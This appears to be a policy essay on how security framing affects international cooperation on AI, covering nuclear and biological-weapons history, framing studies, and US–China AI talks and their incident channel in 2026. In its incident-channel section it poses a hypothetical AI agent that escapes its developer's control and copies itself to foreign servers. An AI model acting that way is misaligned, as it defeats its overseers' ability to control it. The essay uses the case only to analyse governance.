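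Sears thought the outcome depended on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of the domestic groups promoting each account, and the beliefs of political leaders. He examined three cases: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for such control before anyone had tested a bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

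*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Sears's three conditions were all unfavourable. One country had the bomb and another was rushing to build it, and the scientists who favoured international control lost influence to officials who did not. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) reports that President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control.

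Efforts to restrict biological weapons were more successful. Britain proposed a separate treaty on them in 1968, President Nixon renounced the American weapons in November 1969, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. By then both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, so changes in their biological arsenals would not upset the balance of power. American generals saw little use for the weapons, and Nixon warned that they could cause global epidemics.

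Sears counted AI as a failed case because the great powers had not agreed that it threatened everyone. His account ends before governments held their first AI safety summit in November 2023.

### Weaknesses in the theory

A rivalry between great powers can produce both the security language and the failure to cooperate. If so, the language does not cause the failure, and replacing "national security" with "humanity" in a press release would change little. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the rivalry. However, Sears gave domestic advocates and leaders' beliefs a separate role, which leaves some room for persuasion.

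He also counts an attempt to present something as a threat to humanity as a failure if governments do not do enough to reduce the danger. A researcher testing his theory therefore has to establish which account prevailed from speeches and records of the time, because inferring it from the outcome would make the test circular.

Scholars disagree about which attempts to treat a danger as a threat to humanity have succeeded. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reports that Sears counted efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons as a success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that all such attempts have failed for nuclear weapons and climate change. They argue that this is partly because policymakers "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent conditions.

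*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* offers another explanation. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, so each generation has a reason to keep them, even though relying on them for ever would eventually lead to catastrophe. Governments might similarly keep a dangerous AI system, even if they feared no rival, because it was useful every day and a disaster was unlikely in any particular year.

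### Studies of AI language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI as a security matter. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "militarization", and counted them.

In Biden's 2023 order, regulation accounted for 20.32 per cent of the coded passages and militarization for 1.60 per cent. In the National Security Commission's report, which referred to China 696 times, regulation accounted for 3.34 per cent and militarization for 10.67 per cent. Most of the scientific texts presented AI as a danger to humanity, but *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, presented China as the threat.

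The authors suggest that an organisation's mandate shapes its language, because a defence commission looks for enemies while a regulator looks for risks. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the president's politics also matter.

The study selected government texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so its counts cannot show how common security language is in American policy as a whole. It also did not measure what governments did afterwards, which can differ from what their texts emphasize. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, the same month his administration tightened chip controls on China. Judging his policy by the order's risk language would have meant missing the chip controls, the measure that mattered most to Beijing.

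Guo and Zhang, who compared American, European and Chinese texts, go further. They argue that the meanings of "safety" differ so much that coordination fails even when all three governments sincerely want it. They call this "structural incommensurability".

Guo and Zhang counted how often two terms appeared together in a sliding 15-word window, then converted the counts into a score on which 0 means as often as chance would predict and 1 means always. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242).

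The counts behind these scores are very uneven. A word that appears once in a text normally falls into 15 successive windows. "Health" falls into 975 windows in the EU texts, so it must appear at least 65 times. "Stability" falls into 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine appearances. "Robustness" falls into only 15 windows in the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". It therefore seems to appear once, right beside "safety", so the finding about what Americans mean by safety may rest on a single phrase.

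The authors acknowledge that official texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ. Governments have also reached agreements while defining key terms differently. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the meaning of peace and democracy, but in 1972 they agreed on how many missile launchers each could have. A limit on training compute is also numerical.

### Experiments on public opinion

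An experiment that varies only the stated reason can show whether that reason changes people's minds, which counting words cannot. The closest one on AI is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American opinion.

The researchers told all participants that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three messages:

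- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could raise that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist and common-humanity messages had little effect on the answers. The warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Most people did not see the two policies as opposites, and the correlation between the answers was only −0.05.

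The nationalist message did not make people much less willing to cooperate, which is mild evidence against the idea that security language alone hardens opinion. But everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race, so the experiment could not show how people respond when nobody mentions one. The two warnings about war also came from different celebrities, so it is hard to tell whether the argument or the speaker mattered.

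No published experiment appears to show people the same AI restriction with different official reasons. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants in seven countries chose between sets of rules whose features the researchers varied. They preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. The researchers did not vary the stated reason for the rules.

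Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Such results suggest that leaders who wanted an agreement would have some public support, but they are weak evidence of how security officials in Washington or Beijing would react to each other's reasons for restricting AI.

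### The case for a security label

Governments usually sign arms control treaties because they expect to be safer, and they rarely have to put humanity's interests above their own country's. Belfield gives the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their anti-ballistic missile defences, because strong defences on one side would have given the other a reason to build more missiles. They remained enemies, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hatz reports a similar argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

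Measures that a government takes to protect its own country can also protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a country that fears an attack at home and makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology. The safeguards would hinder terrorists anywhere. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call national security a potential "stepping stone" to action on behalf of humanity, since a government can act at home sooner than it can organise a global conference.

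Presenting an issue as a security matter also brings it money and attention. Legislators who hesitate to fund a new safety office often find money for defence, and a president who ignores a science ministry will usually read a warning from an intelligence agency.

Security officials have much of what a negotiation needs, including ways to check compliance and concessions that a rival wants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections blocked arms control agreements for years. The superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s and checked each other's compliance with satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies, most of which belonged to their security agencies. Security officials also have more influence over concessions. A science minister cannot relax a chip control, but a national security adviser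 may persuade the president to do it.

The same money and attention can also go into a race to develop AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that treating AI leadership as national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have used the security argument too. Amazon told the government in 2025 that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security.

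Much of the disagreement depends on which threat officials name. If they fear that anybody could use AI to make a pathogen, or that people could lose control of an AI system, a rival government has reason to fear the same thing. If they fear the rival's progress, the two governments have nothing to agree on, because every gain for one is a loss for the other. Officials can call either fear a national security concern, so an official who wants cooperation should name the particular danger in the text of the restriction and not mention keeping a lead.

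Countries that share a fear may still fail to agree on a treaty. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also reveal its military secrets. Agreements have the best chance when inspectors can easily tell a banned activity from a permitted one and the banned activity takes place apart from other military work.

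AI in general fails both tests, because the same chips can run a weapon or a translation service. The paper rates a limit on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as more promising, if governments kept the data centres that train it separate from the computers that run military AI. Security framing could work against this separation. If an agency moved the training of its most advanced models to a secret military base, the models would be safer from theft but much harder to inspect.

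### Biological weapons as a test

The Biological Weapons Convention can be cited in support of both national-security and common-good framings. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly out of self-interest, since it already had nuclear weapons and did not want cheap germ weapons to spread to its adversaries. But the governments that drafted the treaty wrote in the preamble that they were acting "for the sake of all mankind". They also let any member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none of the 189 members has used this clause.

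The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the 1970s it greatly expanded the programme under cover of civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations only in 1992. Belfield asks whether the treaty should count as a success, since the Soviet programme was the largest in history and the only one whose capacity approached that of nuclear weapons.

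Sears's theory better explains why the Soviet Union cheated than why it signed. Soviet leaders had agreed in public that these weapons threatened everyone, but they apparently feared the United States more. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has described how the United States used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about a secret American germ weapons programme. If Soviet leaders believed these reports, they had reason to think giving up their own weapons would leave them exposed. The episode also counts against the idea that security agencies are natural peacemakers, because one part of the American government may have undermined another part's negotiations.

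Self-interest also explains the cheating, which weakens the view that self-interest makes treaties work. Once the United States had disarmed, the Soviet Union could gain an advantage by keeping its weapons, and the treaty gave nobody the power to inspect its laboratories. A government that signs a treaty for its own benefit will comply only if it still benefits from doing so later, and a real chance of being caught is the most dependable reason to comply.

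Rivalry between the superpowers only partly explains why the treaty has no inspections. American drug companies lobbied against an inspection system in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, because they feared losing trade secrets. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still lists the lack of monitoring among the treaty's weaknesses. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States. Without inspectors, an innocent government has no accepted way to clear itself.

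The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, which was already about half a century old when the treaty opened for signature. But the treaty gave other governments a public rule to follow and a reason to demand an explanation from those that broke it. A government that wants these weapons now has to hide them, which makes it harder to train soldiers to use them or to threaten an enemy with them.

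*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel between the treaty's verification problems and those of AI. But Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted, whereas armies, companies and hospitals all want better AI, so they would give up far more by agreeing to hold back. Training a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory inside a vaccine factory. As long as that remains true, a limit on the largest training runs would be harder to agree on than the ban on germ weapons but easier to check.

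## Security framing and cooperation: the record of AI talks since 2023

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI risk at large summits on making AI safe and in talks between Washington and Beijing on military use and national security. The summits should have achieved more if security language drives rivals apart, and the Washington–Beijing talks should have achieved more if governments cooperate mainly to protect themselves. None of the seven outcomes in the table sets a binding limit on what anyone may build.

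| Framing | Outcome | Participants | Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study shared risks and meet again | Whether the later summits and a scientific report followed (they did) |
| Safety | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK refused | Open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI | Almost nothing |
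| Safety | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Wider access to AI and voluntary sharing of tools | Whether the shared collections of tools exist |
| Safety | Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Whether companies publish outside tests |
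| Security | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Security | Incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Whether the channel exists, but not whether both sides report honestly |
| Security | Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | US and China | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions | Nothing |

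### The safety summits

The Bletchley summit, held in England, is the best evidence that safety language can bring rivals together. China signed the declaration two weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety. Its interim version of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

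At later summits, it was harder to get both the United States and China to sign anything demanding. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China did not. In Paris, where Vance attacked excessive regulation, the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but its complaint was that the text was vague on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

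The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and focuses on spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The Paris Call is more specific, and far fewer governments signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

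### The US–China agreements

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul supported a declaration on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it.

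Two months later, President Biden and President Xi affirmed almost the same principle. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two presidents also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the published accounts of the meeting do not go that far. A country could use AI to search radar data for missiles and still honour the statement. The promise also required nothing new of the United States, which had already adopted the policy in 2022. Still, China accepted in a two-way security talk what it had not accepted at a meeting of 60 countries, which somewhat supports the view that rivals reach agreement most easily on dangers to themselves.

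The scope of the November 2026 military understanding is less clear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

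Voice of America reported that Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

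### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026, during talks in New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented it as a communication channel, not a treaty.

Both governments confirmed the plan within a week, after Xi's visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) mentions a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House published nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence",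 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the Chinese text does not use it.

The difference in name does little harm, but both texts leave out Bessent's condition that an incident must affect national security, and neither defines an incident. If an AI agent made in Shanghai escaped its developer's control and copied itself to servers in Ohio without damaging anything, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official could doubt that it threatened national security. If a criminal gang used an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, that would be both an AI incident and a threat to national security. A cyberattack by one government's own spies would most clearly affect national security, but that government would be very unlikely to report it. The channel is likely to work best for accidents and crime, where the two governments have less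 to hide from each other.

Public statements about the US-China AI channel do not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union specified what to report and when in a 1971 agreement, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. From 1988, permanently staffed centres handled other nuclear notifications.

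A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue for establishing routine contact early.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it was working. China had also scheduled the dialogue's next exchange for November, but it is unclear whether experts met separately from the leaders.

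### Keeping chip controls out of the talks

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that this is the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The two governments agreed on nothing in Geneva, where China raised American restrictions, but they had a plan within six days in New York, where chips were excluded.

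The separation may not deserve the credit, because the two governments have also reached modest agreements without it. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, while the dispute over chips was well under way. The circumstances also differed, since the Geneva meeting was a first meeting between officials, whereas Bessent's proposal came four days before a summit at which both leaders wanted something to announce.

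The separation was also less clear than Greer's remark suggests. Bessent led the talks on incidents, and in November his department helped direct the new rule on rented chips. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Bessent himself said that competition had "nothing to do" with the agreement on human involvement, and in the same interview argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

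Keeping AI talks separate from chip controls makes sense for a small step such as an incident channel. China cannot demand chips in return for a warning about a runaway agent, and American officials cannot be accused of selling a security control to get that warning. Separation would be a handicap in a larger negotiation, because relaxing the chip controls would be one of the few things Washington could offer if it ever wanted China to limit its biggest training runs and let inspectors verify the limits.

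### The October draft and the November chip rule

China published its draft export controls on AI, Announcement No. 48, three weeks after the two governments had agreed on the channel. The draft does not seem to have disturbed the talks. In his reported remarks on 10 and 20 November, Bessent described the dialogue as going ahead and did not mention the draft. This is not surprising, since the controls are not yet binding and would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models online.

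The American rule on rented chips was a harder test because it came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and directly concerned Chinese companies. The leaders still met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on military AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over chips remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) considered the new curbs a threat to the relationship, so the rule may still harm it later.

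The controls could still interfere with the channel. To explain how an agent broke into a network, a Chinese laboratory might have to describe technology for finding software flaws, some of which the draft would restrict from export. An American engineer who sent technical details to Beijing could face the same problem under US export rules. Neither government has announced an exemption for incident reports, so the engineers who understand an incident best might have to wait for a licence before explaining it.

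### The institutes' new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models, and both later dropped the word "safety".

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The change ended its work on some social harms but left catastrophic risk in its remit, including research on how people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute.

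The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He then gave the centre the national security tasks of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and examining rivals' systems for hidden flaws. He also told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September the centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models weaker than American ones and easier to hijack.

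A body with those tasks is an awkward partner for Beijing, because a Chinese laboratory that shared a weakness in its model with the centre might see it published in the next report. But the American institute had no joint testing with China to lose. Ten members, including the EU, set up an international network of such institutes in November 2024, and China has never been a member. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

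Allies kept cooperating after the renaming, as the British and American tests of Fable 5 and of models' hacking ability in mid-2026 show. The national security framing may even have made this easier, since the two countries already share a great deal of secret intelligence. But the work most useful to a treaty with China is now done by institutions that treat China as a threat.

### Safety work that rivals can share

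Cooperation on safety research can be a security risk. One common technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model better behaved and more useful. A government that shares such a technique with a rival may improve the rival's products.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical work avoids this problem. They assess four areas of research against four dangers of joint work: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, helping a rival more than oneself, revealing secrets, and giving a rival a chance to cause harm.

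| Area | Example | Main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One country shapes the standard to suit itself | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | A partner uses them to build dangerous systems | Harder |
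| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons | The tests reveal secret knowledge of weapons | Harder |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because a method for measuring a training run does not make anyone's model more capable. A dishonest partner could hide a backdoor in the measuring tool and use it to fake compliance. One proposal is to develop such tools in public and pay people who find flaws in them. A security label could do damage here if it led officials to classify the work, because that would remove the outside scrutiny that lets each side trust the result.

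The Cold War offers a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

By this analysis, the incident channel is a good place to begin. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that governments agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who should receive which information, all details the channel lacks. Bessent's other plan, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, covers both easier and harder areas for cooperation. Two governments can safely compare how long a test should last or who should run it, but they would be unwise to exchange the questions they use to find out whether a model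 can help design a pathogen.

The ranking rests on judgement, not on a measurement of what past cooperation gave away. It compares risks without estimating benefits, so joint work on evaluations might be worth more than a shared definition, despite the greater risk.

Scientists have meanwhile kept working together. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and researchers cannot make commitments for their governments.

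### Other explanations for the record

Bessent was still talking about AI as a rivalry with China shortly before he made his offer. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Eleven days before he proposed the alert system, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez (2026), *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Talk of rivalry did not prevent a small agreement, which counts against a simple reading of Sears's theory that such talk defeats cooperation. But it may have kept the agreement small. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

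The leaders' relationship explains the timing of the talks better than the security label does. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. Bessent called this unprecedented for a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described Trump seeking friendship while his agencies imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI. A change of president could therefore affect the talks more than a change in how they are framed.

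Dangerous models gave the American and Chinese governments something to discuss, but the June alarm over Fable 5 cannot be the reason they began, because the two presidents had already agreed in May to launch talks, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The alarm may have shaped the agenda, since Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans intended to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). If they are right, rivalry was part of the American motive for talking.

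Trade bargaining may be the strongest explanation. The same Chinese list of outcomes includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. A government that wants to keep a trade truce alive has reason to add a promise that commits it to very little, such as a channel with no staff and no definition of an incident. But the two governments could have added another farm purchase instead, so their choice of AI incidents suggests that officials on both sides saw some use in warnings.

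The coming months will help show which explanation is right. Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), so it should run out around 10 January 2027 unless they renew it. China has suspended unrelated talks before, halting climate talks and several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If officials keep staffing the incident channel after the truce collapses, they value it for its own sake, but if the channel ends too, it was probably part of the trade deal.
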